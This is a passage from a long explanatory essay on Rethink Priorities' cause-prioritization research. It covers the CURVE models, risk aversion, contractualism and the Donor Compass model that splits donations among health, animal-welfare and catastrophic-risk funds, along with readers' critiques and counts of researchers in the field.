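| High, then low | Constant | 0.0089 (about three days) | $3.2 billion |
| High, then low | Grows steadily | 0.91 | $330 billion |
| High, then low | Grows with the cube of time, as in settling space | 54,600 | $20 quadrillion |

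The last figure in the third column is about 110 million times the first. Muñoz Morán also found that the result depends on how long a project's effect lasts. He doubted that many effects last more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later.

The team concluded that nobody should be confident in any one estimate. But someone who maximizes expected value has to average over the scenarios, and the largest one dominates the average. A person who gives the last row a 1 percent chance and ignores the other rows still values the project at 546 years, over a million times the figure in the first row. So doubts about the time of perils do little to stop a strict maximizer from choosing to work on existential risk, unless the doubts are extreme or the project may well backfire.

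Fischer and Clatterbuck argued that the case for existential risk needs many uncertain premises. For instance, people must build safe and very powerful AI, and that AI must then protect them from the other dangers. If five such premises each have a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. They thought that betting on so many uncertain premises might be fanatical. Most people would not call betting on a 3 percent chance fanatical, though, so the objection needs either much lower odds or another reason to reject the bet.

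Another report in the series gave such a reason, which is that forecasts get worse further into the future. According to Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence*, the team used the results of development economics trials over one to twenty years to measure how uncertainty grows, and showed how someone might put less weight on longer-term estimates. Suppose a person starts with a rough expectation and then sees a forecast that is equally uncertain. Each gets half the weight. If the forecast's variance, a measure of its uncertainty, becomes four times as large, its weight falls to a fifth. A reader of the outside review *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* objected that the person's starting expectation should also become less certain over time. If both variances grow fourfold, the forecast keeps half the weight. Twenty years of data on aid programs are also weak evidence about how uncertainty grows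 over the next thousand years.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy offers a choice between two buttons. Button A has a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people. Button B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. B has the higher expected value, at 12 lives against 9.9, but many people would press A. The team distinguished three attitudes that could affect the choice:

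- *Aversion to the worst outcomes* means giving extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out.
- *Aversion to making no difference* means giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.
- *Aversion to ambiguity* means avoiding bets whose probabilities are themselves very uncertain.

To see how they differ, suppose that 10 people are sure to die of an illness unless they are treated, and that a dam has a 1 percent chance of bursting, which would kill 1,200 others. Button A treats the illness and button B makes the dam safe.

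Someone averse to the worst outcomes worries most about the dam bursting. One formula for this attitude squares the probability of doing better than the worst case, so the 99 percent chance that the dam holds counts as 98 percent and the disaster gets about twice its normal weight. Someone averse to making no difference squares the chance that the button saves anyone, which hardly affects A but makes B almost worthless. To illustrate aversion to ambiguity, suppose experts disagree about whether the dam's chance of bursting is 0.2 or 1.8 percent, and a cautious person gives the lower estimate three-quarters of the weight.

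| Attitude | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | 9.9 saved | 12 saved | B |
| Avoid the worst outcomes | About 24 deaths, after weighting | 10 deaths | B, by more |
| Avoid making no difference | 9.8 saved, after weighting | 0.12 saved, after weighting | A |
| Avoid ambiguity | 9.9 saved | 7.2 saved, after weighting | A |

Duffy's third button, C, has a 3 percent chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1 percent chance of killing 1,800. Its expected value is 18 lives, the highest of the three. But under the same squaring formula, someone averse to making no difference scores it at about −35, which is worse than pressing no button.

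Several existential risk projects had the same problem in Duffy's results. She modeled a "risky" project, with a higher expected value but a greater chance of failing or backfiring, and a "conservative" one. She scored both assuming their effects would last 100 to 1,000 years, and again assuming 10,000 to 100,000 years. A score of 3 in the table means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. Scores can be compared only within a column.

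| Project | Expected value | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project, longer effect | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative existential risk project, longer effect | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky existential risk project, shorter effect | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative existential risk project, shorter effect | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
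| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth columns push a donor away from risky work to prevent extinction, as the buttons would suggest. In the second column, fear of the worst outcomes strengthened the case for helping hens more than the case for preventing extinction. This is more surprising, since such fear sounds like a reason to care more about extinction, but in Duffy's model a world in which billions of hens are suffering terribly is also one of the worst outcomes, and it probably already exists.

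Even a mild aversion to making no difference changes the ranking. An expected value maximizer would give up saving 10 people for sure if the chance of saving 1,000 were just over 1 percent. In Duffy's model, a donor who would want at least a 3 percent chance should reject all four existential risk projects. The table uses 5 percent, which Duffy chose from intuition and a Twitter poll.

Cage-free campaigns beat bednets under nearly every attitude to risk, although the result depends on the moral weights. If a hen's welfare range is only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns are probably still better, but by less than a factor of ten. Risk aversion also changes choices within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24 percent chance of success had about the same expected value as bednets, but modest aversion to making no difference cut its relative value by at least half.

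Aversion to making no difference is hard to defend for someone who mainly cares about the people helped. If 1,000 donors each press a separate button B, they save 12,000 people on average, against 9,900 with A, and the chance that they save nobody is about 1 in 23,000. This argument is weaker for extinction, because there is only one future to save, so the donors' bets succeed or fail together. By 2024 Clatterbuck had become less inclined toward aversion to making no difference, but more averse to ambiguity after seeing how many estimates depended on exact probabilities that nobody knows.

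*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each be a good reason for a donor to split money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

### What a donor could say to a poor parent

The series also considered people who reject adding up benefits altogether. *Contractualism* is the theory that morality depends on what people can justify to each person affected. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that this theory favors bednets, which the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) provides. It asks readers to imagine moving their money from bednets to reducing existential risk, then explaining why to a desperately poor person whose child may die as a result.

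Suppose a bed net lowers one child's chance of dying by 0.3 percentage points, while a large program against extinction lowers everyone's by 0.01 points. The child then has a claim 30 times as strong as anyone else's. An expected value maximizer would add up the claims of eight billion people, but a contractualist would compare them one at a time and choose the net. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, likewise argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

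A reader of *If contractualism, then AMF* replied with a case about two missiles. One will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other will kill 1,000 unidentified people in the world's large cities. If ten million people live in those cities, each faces only a 1-in-10,000 risk, so this kind of contractualist must save Bob and let the 1,000 die. Another reader worried that a society of contractualists might have trouble coordinating on problems like climate change, where each person's contribution makes little difference.

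The team answered that it was not defending contractualism, only arguing that anyone who gives such views some credence probably shouldn't put all their money into reducing existential risk. That makes sense for a donor who divides a budget among moral views, but a donor who acts only on the most plausible view could still give everything to one cause.

### Readers' objections to the model

Readers disagreed about how much of the future to count. One commenter thought surviving the present danger could be worth 10^70 happy lives, and that the model undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20. The team replied that users could extend the cutoff date and assume near-light-speed travel or a quintillion minds per star. It added that larger populations wouldn't change the basic choice, because the expected value was already enormous and the choice still depended on the donor's attitude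 to risk. Another commenter doubted the 10^70 figure, arguing that a future that large requires the world to stay almost perfectly safe for an extremely long time, and that people rarely give such outcomes a low enough probability.

The same two commenters pointed out that the model counts the long-term effects of preventing extinction but not those of bednets or hen campaigns. This is a serious gap for a longtermist, because if a bednet program makes extinction even slightly more or less likely, perhaps by changing economic growth, that effect could outweigh the lives it saves directly.

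Others distrusted the default numbers. One noticed that a project against natural disasters came out about as well as two AI projects, even though natural disasters are extremely unlikely to end humanity. The team explained that much of the disaster project's value came from preventing smaller catastrophes, but it also advised putting "very little trust" in the defaults. It had hoped to offer authoritative numbers but could not agree on them. A critic thought that $8 billion should buy more than a 3 percent chance of success in AI safety. The team answered that the technical problem might be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough to solve without it, and that getting companies and governments to adopt a solution could be harder still.

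A more basic weakness is that the model draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where people spread fastest through space, the expected value of preventing extinction could be massively negative. It knew of no strong reason to expect this link, but an unforeseen one could also reverse the ranking.

The common unit also posed problems. Health statisticians now design it to measure health alone, so relieving a dying cancer patient's pain may count for very little. A commenter also doubted that it could measure the welfare of hens. Rethink Priorities (2024) agreed that the choice of unit deserved more attention.

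### What the series said about AI

Rethink Priorities concluded in the series that work on existential risk, including AI, beats the best animal and health projects on some assumptions but not others, and that the case for a clear win usually depends on very unlikely outcomes with enormous value. The series did not estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or recommend how to divide money between AI and other causes. The organisation's two chief executives said it had decided to keep calculating expected value but also to consult risk-averse theories. Rethink Priorities later drew on its research into priorities for a fund that divides donations among three causes.

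The reports give more detail on which kinds of AI work suit a cautious donor. Clatterbuck warned that she was speculating, but suggested that AI governance and testing look fairly safe under all three kinds of risk aversion. A pause in AI development looks riskier, because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and building more capable AI agents looks worst. She also noted that extinction may not be the worst outcome. A person who most wants to avoid a long and miserable AI dictatorship should care about how humanity survives as well as whether it does. The model cannot help with this, because it assumes future lives are as good as present ones.

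In its 2024 agenda, the team worried that people who choose to work on catastrophic risks tend to be comfortable with projects that are unlikely to succeed. If so, they may be overlooking projects in their field that are more likely to work.

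## Rethink Priorities' model for splitting a budget across causes

Rethink Priorities' 2023 reports could show that one project beats another on a given set of assumptions. A donor with a million dollars also has to decide how much to give to each. If the donor is sure of the assumptions, and the last dollar would do as much good in the top project as the first, that project should get the whole budget. In 2024 Rethink Priorities released two online tools for donors who doubt that either condition holds.

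### From a ranking to a budget

The first tool, the Portfolio Builder, mainly deals with diminishing returns. Users enter estimates of how cost-effective each cause is and how quickly extra money becomes less effective, along with an attitude to risk. According to Rethink Priorities, the tool can then find the best split of a budget or rate a split the user already has in mind.

The second tool, the Moral Parliament, deals with moral disagreement, including disagreement among one person's own views. Users choose several worldviews and give each a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A worldview with a credence of 0.5 gets half the delegates in an imaginary parliament, which divides money among projects by a method the user picks. *Navigating donation dilemmas* lists eight of these methods, including several kinds of voting and two kinds of bargaining.

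The tool's 19 projects are invented. One, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for laws against existential threats. Its default effects were more than 1,000 times as large as those of a tuberculosis project, yet it did poorly under all three methods in a demonstration. With effects ten times larger, it was favored under two of the methods but not under approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. A delegate who cares only about people alive now has no reason to change their vote, however many people might live in the future. When the team filled the parliament with the views that effective altruists had reported in a survey, the recommended split varied dramatically with the method.

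In May 2026 Rethink Priorities combined both ideas in one model and used it to divide donations to its Cross-Cause Fund among eight funds run by other organizations. A companion quiz, the Donor Compass, runs the model on a user's answers.

### Scoring eight funds

Rethink Priorities wanted at least one fund each for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It also had to be confident in a fund's grants and have enough data to estimate their effects. It rates whole funds because it does not have the staff to vet many single interventions. This is a compromise. Rethink Priorities justifies the project by arguing that donors should compare interventions directly instead of first dividing money by cause, but each of the eight funds works within one cause.

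The model first simulates what each fund achieves. It measures health funds in years of life saved, years of illness avoided and incomes doubled for a year. It measures animal funds in years of suffering avoided in each species, and the rest in years of human life saved by preventing catastrophes. The simulations produce a spread of possible results for six periods, from the first five years to everything more than 500 years away.

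The model also uses a set of worldviews, 14 at launch. Each had its own credence, moral weights, attitude to risk and weight for each time period. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30 percent, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years in the future.

Every fund then gets a score under every worldview. For one type of effect, the formula is:

score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

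Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this to GiveWell's fund, using data from March 2026. Per million dollars, the fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 in the following eighty. The weighted total is about 12,900 under a worldview that weights these periods at 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70. Adding the benefits to health and income brings the total to 20,024, or about 20 years of life per $1,000. That is close to the 2023 model's figure of 19 for bednets.

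The table shows the scores of five funds under two worldviews that differ only in their attitude to risk. Both count only humans and give the period after 500 years a weight of 0.10.

| Fund | Risk-neutral | Skeptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (engineered and natural diseases) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
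| Longview Philanthropy's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell's All Grants Fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The first three scores in the middle column are enormous because they include all the generations who would live if humanity survived. Even if the far future had a weight of one in a trillion, the biosecurity fund would still score over a quadrillion times as high as GiveWell's. In practice, the far future therefore determines the result under a risk-neutral worldview unless it has zero weight.

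The skeptical attitude gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1 percent of the normal weight at the 99th, and none from the 99.9th upward. This can turn a good score into a bad one. Suppose a grant has a 1 percent chance of saving a million people and a 0.5 percent chance of killing a million. On average it saves 5,000. The skeptic almost ignores the chance of saving a million but counts the chance of killing a million in full, which leaves an average of about 5,000 deaths. GiveWell's score barely changes because its results vary much less.

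### Spending it two million dollars at a time

After scoring the funds, the model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that just received money. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* explains that each fund has a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls as donations accumulate. When the multiplier is 0.5, another dollar does half as much good as the first.

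Under the risk-neutral worldview in the table, the model allocates a $10 million budget entirely to biosecurity. With $100 million, allocated in steps of $10 million, it gives $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear safety. The scores of these two funds start within 1 percent of each other, so a slight fall in one fund's multiplier is enough to put the other fund ahead. The AI fund gets nothing because its score starts at about a tenth of the biosecurity fund's. It would receive money only after the multipliers of both other funds had fallen to about 0.1.

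### Five ways to settle one disagreement

When worldviews disagree, the model needs an *aggregation method*, a rule for turning several sets of scores into one split. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in worldview A, which scores fund X at 10 and fund Y at 4. The donor's other 0.4 is in worldview B, which scores X at 1 and Y at 100. Ignoring diminishing returns, five methods give these answers:

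| Method | Rule | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| My favorite theory | Follow the worldview with the highest credence | 100% | 0% |
| Maximin | Make the lowest score that any worldview gives the split as high as possible | 91% | 9% |
| Proportional shares | Let each worldview's delegate spend a share equal to its credence | 60% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining | Maximize the product of the delegates' gains | 34% | 66% |
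| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Average the scores, weighted by credence | 0% | 100% |

The last method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. X averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and Y averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 100 = 42.4. Y therefore gets the whole budget, even though the donor thinks A is more likely to be right.

In *Nash bargaining*, the delegates negotiate. They choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal, and a delegate with a higher credence has more bargaining power. Because the gains are multiplied, doubling one delegate's gain matters as much as doubling another's, however large the scores are. If either delegate gains nothing, the product is zero, so neither can be ignored.

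The 34 percent for X assumes that no money is spent if the talks fail. If each delegate would instead spend their own share, the result would be a 60–40 split, and neither could do better without the other doing worse. Bargaining helps both when another option scores higher than that split for each of them. For example, if a third fund scored 9 under A and 90 under B, giving it the whole budget would raise A's score from 7.6 to 9 and B's from 40.6 to 90.

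Every method in the table has a serious drawback. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* gives an example in which a village can feed itself only by clearing a forest where rare monkeys live. Following only the favorite theory, which has a credence of 0.4, would save the forest, even though two other theories with a combined credence of 0.6 support clearing it. Averaging has the reverse problem, because a theory with very little credence can determine the choice if its claims are extreme enough. Someone who gives even a tiny credence to the idea that felling a tree is as bad as killing many people would have to save the forest for the sake of the trees. Maximin has the same weakness.

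Averaging also requires scores in a common unit, which was a problem in comparing hens with people too. If B's scores were 0.01 and 1 instead of 1 and 100, its score for Y would still be 100 times its score for X, but X would have the higher average, by 6.0 to 2.8. The change would not affect proportional shares or the bargain.

Philosophers have tried to avoid these problems. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) found that a theory with a very low credence is somewhat less likely to determine the decision under bargaining than under averaging. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) noted that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credences. No existing theory of moral uncertainty supported this practice, so they developed one based on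 bargaining. Rethink Priorities later commissioned a report on aggregation from Lloyd.

The choice of method greatly changes the allocation, even with the model's own data. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives the risk-neutral worldview in the earlier table a credence of 0.2 and the skeptical one 0.8. Proportional shares send $2 million to biosecurity and $8 million to GiveWell. Averaging sends all $10 million to biosecurity, because a fifth of 10^31 is still far more than 20,000. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory.

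The model therefore uses several methods (nine at launch). Each produces a split of the $200 million, and the final split is the average of these, weighted by the team's credence in each method. This limits how much any one method can distort the result. If a method with a credence of 0.1 assigns everything to one fund, it determines where only 10 percent of the money goes. But averaging the splits is itself the proportional method, applied to methods instead of worldviews, so the team still had to choose a method for combining the others.

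### Where the money goes

A reader of the launch announcement cited 46 percent for animal welfare, and another put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share at 13 percent. A later comment said that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare. Together, these figures imply roughly the following split:

| Cause | Approximate share | Funds |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 46% | EA Animal Welfare Fund (13%); two funds at The Navigation Fund, one for cage-free campaigns and one for farm animals in general |
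| Global catastrophic risks | 36% | Sentinel Bio; Longview's nuclear and AI funds |
| Global health | 18% | GiveWell's All Grants Fund; Lead Exposure Action Fund |

The three catastrophic-risk funds together get about a third of the money, so AI alone presumably gets less than the third that the later commenter thought it got. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* says the team is less confident in the split among those three than in the rest. On these shares, about $460,000 of the donor's million dollars would go to animals, $360,000 to preventing catastrophes and $180,000 to human health.

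The same commenter felt that animals should not get so much more than people. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* replies that most of the beings who can plausibly suffer are animals, that some projects help huge numbers of them cheaply, and that the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The share for animals stays below 100 percent because some worldviews give great weight to future people, others give animals very little, and animal funds run out of excellent opportunities sooner than health funds do. If animal funds do run out sooner, their share should fall as the budget grows.

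The credences also determine much of the budget split. In one of Rethink Priorities' worked examples, a worldview that values animals has a credence of 0.4, so animal funds get 40 percent of the budget under proportional shares. In cases like this, a reader who objects to the share is objecting to the credence.

Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund has since distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. If the launch shares still applied, about $320,000 of that went to animal welfare.

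The distribution was only about a third of one of the model's hundred $2 million steps. Rethink Priorities defends the $200 million budget by comparing its donors to parts of a single "megadonor" whose giving would use up the best opportunities. The comparison makes sense if other people give most of the $200 million in similar proportions. If they do not, the model accounts for diminishing returns that have not happened yet, and the first $700,000 might do more good in fewer funds.

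Some of the recommended amounts are several times the recipient's current budget. The team aims to pay a fund within eight weeks if it has good grants ready, but may hold money back if the fund could not use it soon.

### Why AI does not take everything

One reader doubted that animal charities should get 46 percent when AI might soon transform the world and make their present work irrelevant. At launch, the model allowed for this possibility by taking 40 percent off the score of every fund except the AI one. Davis had chosen the 40 percent figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it.

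He also reported that raising the discount to 90 percent moved little extra money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks. The reduction probably came from the discount's effect on the biosecurity and nuclear funds. The small gain for AI is more surprising, because raising the discount from 40 to 90 percent divides every other fund's value relative to AI by six.

The March scores suggest an explanation. Under the risk-neutral worldview, biosecurity scores about ten times as high as AI before any discount. A 90 percent discount cuts biosecurity's score to 1.12 × 10^30, still just above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10^30. Under the skeptical worldview, the AI fund has a large negative score, so it appears harmful, and discounting other funds doesn't change that. Someone who cares mostly about animals would compare the animal funds with one another, and the discount lowers them all equally.

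The team gives three reasons for not putting everything into AI. Many AI projects are speculative, health programs help people who are suffering now, and even slight risk aversion or doubt about the far future favors spreading the money. The second reason adds little for someone who simply maximizes expected value, because the calculation already counts present suffering. The other two have far more effect in the model.

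If a donor averages only the two worldviews in the table, the biosecurity fund's average is positive when the donor gives the risk-neutral worldview more than about 4 percent credence. For the AI fund, that credence must be more than 96 percent. The gap comes from simulations in which AI grants make extinction more likely. Donors can reasonably worry about that, but nobody has measured how often AI grants have that effect.

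The AI fund's ranking also depends on how the team divides the total risk of extinction among AI, diseases and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities admits that this division is very uncertain and that small changes to it can move a lot of money. For the risk-neutral worldview, the AI fund would overtake biosecurity if its estimate rose slightly more than tenfold, and estimates in this field often differ by more than that. The low share for AI is therefore weak evidence that an extra dollar does less good there. A donor who trusts AI grantmakers more than the team does has a good reason to give them more.

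### The model in November

By November 2026, the team had revised several parts of the model, as Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* shows.

| Part of the model | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| AI's effect on other work | One discount for all funds outside AI | A separate multiplier for each fund, with extinction handled elsewhere |
| Effects in later periods | One weight per period | One factor for effects that fade and another for effects nobody can judge |
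| Animals | One weight, already adjusted for the chance of sentience | A probability that the animal matters, and a weight if it does |

With equal credences, dropping from nine aggregation methods to six would raise each one's influence on the final split from 11 to 17 percent.

The new AI multipliers are an improvement because AI will affect funds differently. A multiplier of 0.6 works like the old discount, while one above 1 means AI makes a fund's work more valuable. Davis had suggested in May that AI might make it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. He also thought biosecurity might deserve a smaller discount than other causes, since stockpiles of protective equipment would help if AI made engineered diseases more likely. The multipliers are still best guesses, but users can now change one fund's multiplier without changing the rest.

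The change to later periods separates views that the old model combined. A person might ignore the year 2600 because they expect a grant's effects to fade by then, because they cannot tell whether the effects would be good or bad, or because they care only about people who already exist. Duffy, who also works on this model, acknowledged in May that a single weight could not separate the last two reasons. The new version has a separate factor for doubts about far-off effects, and the value placed on the lives of people born later can be set separately for each worldview.

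The change for animals matters only to donors who dislike risk. If a chicken has a 50 percent chance of feeling pain as a human does, and otherwise feels none, helping it has the same expected value as helping a chicken that certainly feels pain half as strongly. A risk-averse donor should prefer to help the second chicken, because helping the first may achieve nothing, but the old single weight was the same for both.

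### Who chose the inputs

The most persistent critic at launch admired the work but worried that the researchers' backgrounds could affect the result even if everyone was honest, because the project involved perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half the team had strongly advocated for animal welfare while nobody had a special interest in global health.

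Davis answered that the researchers on the list were not the main contributors. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health, and the organization's health researchers had commented on the assumptions. He also said that supporters of each of the three causes had complained to him that the team favored the other two. The team had published its inputs, so he asked critics to point to the specific ones they thought were wrong.

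That is a good answer for an input such as a chicken's moral weight, which any reader can find and change. It is less convincing for structural choices, such as which 14 worldviews to include, because a reader would need to know what the team left out. Davis also argued that staff often could not predict how an input would affect the split, which made it hard to favor a cause even unconsciously. However, people who can see the result may check it more carefully when it surprises them.

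The critic compared the situation to economics, where Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman both did excellent work and often reached opposite conclusions. Readers of economics can compare the two, but no other group has built a model like Rethink Priorities'. Davis liked the comparison and wished other groups would try to build one. A second team's model, built from the same data, would test for bias better than any list of the staff's past jobs.

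Rethink Priorities has also received money from the organizations behind seven of the eight recommended funds, all except Sentinel Bio. It has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, The Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving, which runs the Lead Exposure Action Fund, and it has done paid research for GiveWell. Davis used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and one current Rethink Priorities employee advises that fund but takes no part in its decisions about Rethink Priorities.

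The organization discloses the payments, charges donors no fee and says that nobody outside it helped choose the funds. The ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Because funders in all three causes pay the organization, it has no obvious reason to favor one cause, but it has more reason to be lenient with existing clients as a group, for example when it decides whether a fund is good enough to include.

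### How exact is 46 percent?

Rethink Priorities says nobody should read its split, with figures like 46 percent, as correct "to the nearest percent," and that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. It publishes a single split because a fund cannot pay out a range, but it could also publish a range to show donors how far a reasonable change in the inputs would move their money. In May the team said it would soon release a detailed analysis of this kind, and in November it was still preparing it.

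The estimate for cage-free campaigns shows how rough some of the inputs are. The team combined two figures for The Humane League, an animal charity:

- An outside evaluator estimated that the charity's cage-free work in 2025 helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar.
- The charity itself reported freeing 2 hens per dollar from 2015 to 2024. The team multiplied this by 6 to 15, to allow for how much sooner the hens left their cages, and then took off 70 percent because the next dollar probably does less than past ones did.

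Weighting the two equally gave an average of 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the team's work, asked where the published range of 3.6 to 22 had come from, and Duffy found that the 22 was a typing error. Grilo also pointed out that the evaluator's figure describes an average dollar already spent, so it also needed a discount, though a smaller one. Even cutting that figure by 70 percent too would only lower the combined estimate to about 5. Rethink Priorities agreed that marginal figures were what mattered, but had found only averages. A reader caught an error within days because the working was published, which supports Davis's case for openness. The published working also shows that some of the model's marginal estimates are past averages with a guessed discount.

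Grilo's larger objection concerned soil animals. Changing how hens are kept changes how much feed they need, and therefore how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimated that the effect on these animals could matter far more than the benefit to the hens, but he did not know whether it was good or bad. Duffy replied that the team had no framework for such side effects and that guessing at them would not be responsible. Grilo found this odd in a model that estimates effects more than 500 years away. Duffy's best answer was that people broadly agree human extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. Another reader would have left out both the soil animals and the far-future effects.

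One user who reviewed the Donor Compass found it hard to interpret. In one question, users choose how much to reduce the value of other causes because of the risk from AI. At 0 percent nothing changes, and at 100 percent only AI work counts, but this user could not tell what 20 or 50 percent would mean. The quiz also didn't explain how the answers led to the split it gave. The advanced mode allows much finer control, but it reminded the user of a raw spreadsheet and used unexplained terms such as "Lexicographic Maximin."

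## How much of this research exists, and what it has changed

In early 2025, the equivalent of about four full-time researchers worked on the kind of comparison that the donor with the million dollars needs. The worldview team at Rethink Priorities based this figure on estimates of how ten organizations in or near effective altruism divided their staff among the three kinds of prioritization.

| Organization | Within-cause | Cause | Cross-cause |
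|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| EA Funds | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious Impact | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 198 | 19.5 | 4 |
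| Share | 89% | 9% | 2% |

Rethink Priorities spent roughly $90,000 per person-year in its first five years. At that rate, four researchers cost about $360,000 a year. Coefficient Giving directed over 2,500 times that amount in 2025.

### Who counts as a prioritization researcher

The team worked mostly from staff lists and brief conversations, and classified people by how wide a range of options they chose among. For instance, it counted all 39 of GiveWell's researchers as within-cause because they choose only among health programs.

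Some other decisions are easier to dispute. Of Open Philanthropy's 59 people, 45 are grantmakers rather than researchers. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies security threats from AI, which doesn't obviously involve ranking causes or interventions. The same is true of 15 people at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom the team included under Rethink Priorities. 80,000 Hours had about three people comparing causes, one comparing interventions across causes and one working within causes. The team moved all five into the first column because 80,000 Hours had just announced that it would concentrate on AI.

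| How to count | Within-cause | Cause | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the team did | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 80,000 Hours by its earlier work | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Without Open Philanthropy's grantmakers | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Without those grantmakers or the two AI policy groups | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Without the Global Priorities Institute | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Cross-cause work makes up at most 3 percent under any of these choices. The last row matters most because the institute, which had employed four-fifths of the people who compared whole causes, closed later that year.

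The count also omits some sizable groups. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (2026) lists nine organizations with at least three people evaluating charities or making grants, and four of them, including Founders Pledge, are missing from the table. The Center on Long-Term Risk is missing too. The team did not try to count individuals who compare causes in their own time, though it suspected that most cause prioritization happens that way.

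One reader objected that the shares depend on how finely people divide causes. If farmed animals and wild animals are separate causes, a researcher who compares them is doing cause prioritization. The team replied that such a comparison still doesn't show whether either kind of animal work is a higher priority than nuclear security.

It is unclear whether 2 percent is too little. The team thought the movement might be badly misallocating its research effort, but three of the four people doing cross-cause research worked on that team, which was raising money to do more of it. The right share depends on whether the good done varies more between causes or between projects within a cause. Suppose the best project in any cause does 50 times as much good as a typical one, while the best cause is only twice as good as the rest. Then finding the best project in the wrong cause does 25 times as much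 good as funding a typical project in the right one, and a field made up mostly of specialists makes sense. If causes differ a thousandfold and projects only fivefold, the specialists are mostly wasting their time. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and doing so would take some cross-cause research.

### The complaint of 2020

The shortage was not new. Hilton (2020), in *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, complained that after nearly a decade bednets and AI research were still at the top of everybody's list. Sam Hilton had run the effective altruism community in London before moving into policy work in the British Parliament, and scored the movement out of ten on five kinds of research:

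- 6 for practical work on improving the long-term future
- 5 for basic investigations and comparisons of many causes
- 2 for advice to people who have political power or media influence rather than money
- 1 for evidence about things that trials can't easily test, such as economic growth and policy change
- 0 for ranking causes under different moral views.

The total is 14 out of 50, or 28 percent. The zero is unfair because, as one commenter more or less pointed out, the Foundational Research Institute had been ranking causes by suffering for seven years. The low mark for policy is easier to defend, because hardly anyone had compared AI policy with nuclear weapons or the design of institutions as work for people with political skill. Even if AI is the most important problem for programmers, AI policy may not be the best choice for those people.

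Hilton offered four explanations. A new research group controls no money and has no audience, so it has no obvious customer for its findings. Other groups also seem to be doing the work already, although some, such as GiveWell and the Future of Humanity Institute, had narrowed their scope once they decided what mattered most. The work requires people who each know ethics, economics and history, and GiveWell had failed to expand its research two years in a row, mainly because it lacked staff. Finally, most funders have already chosen a cause. Rethink Priorities started out keen to compare causes but mostly studied animal welfare, because that was what it could get funding for.

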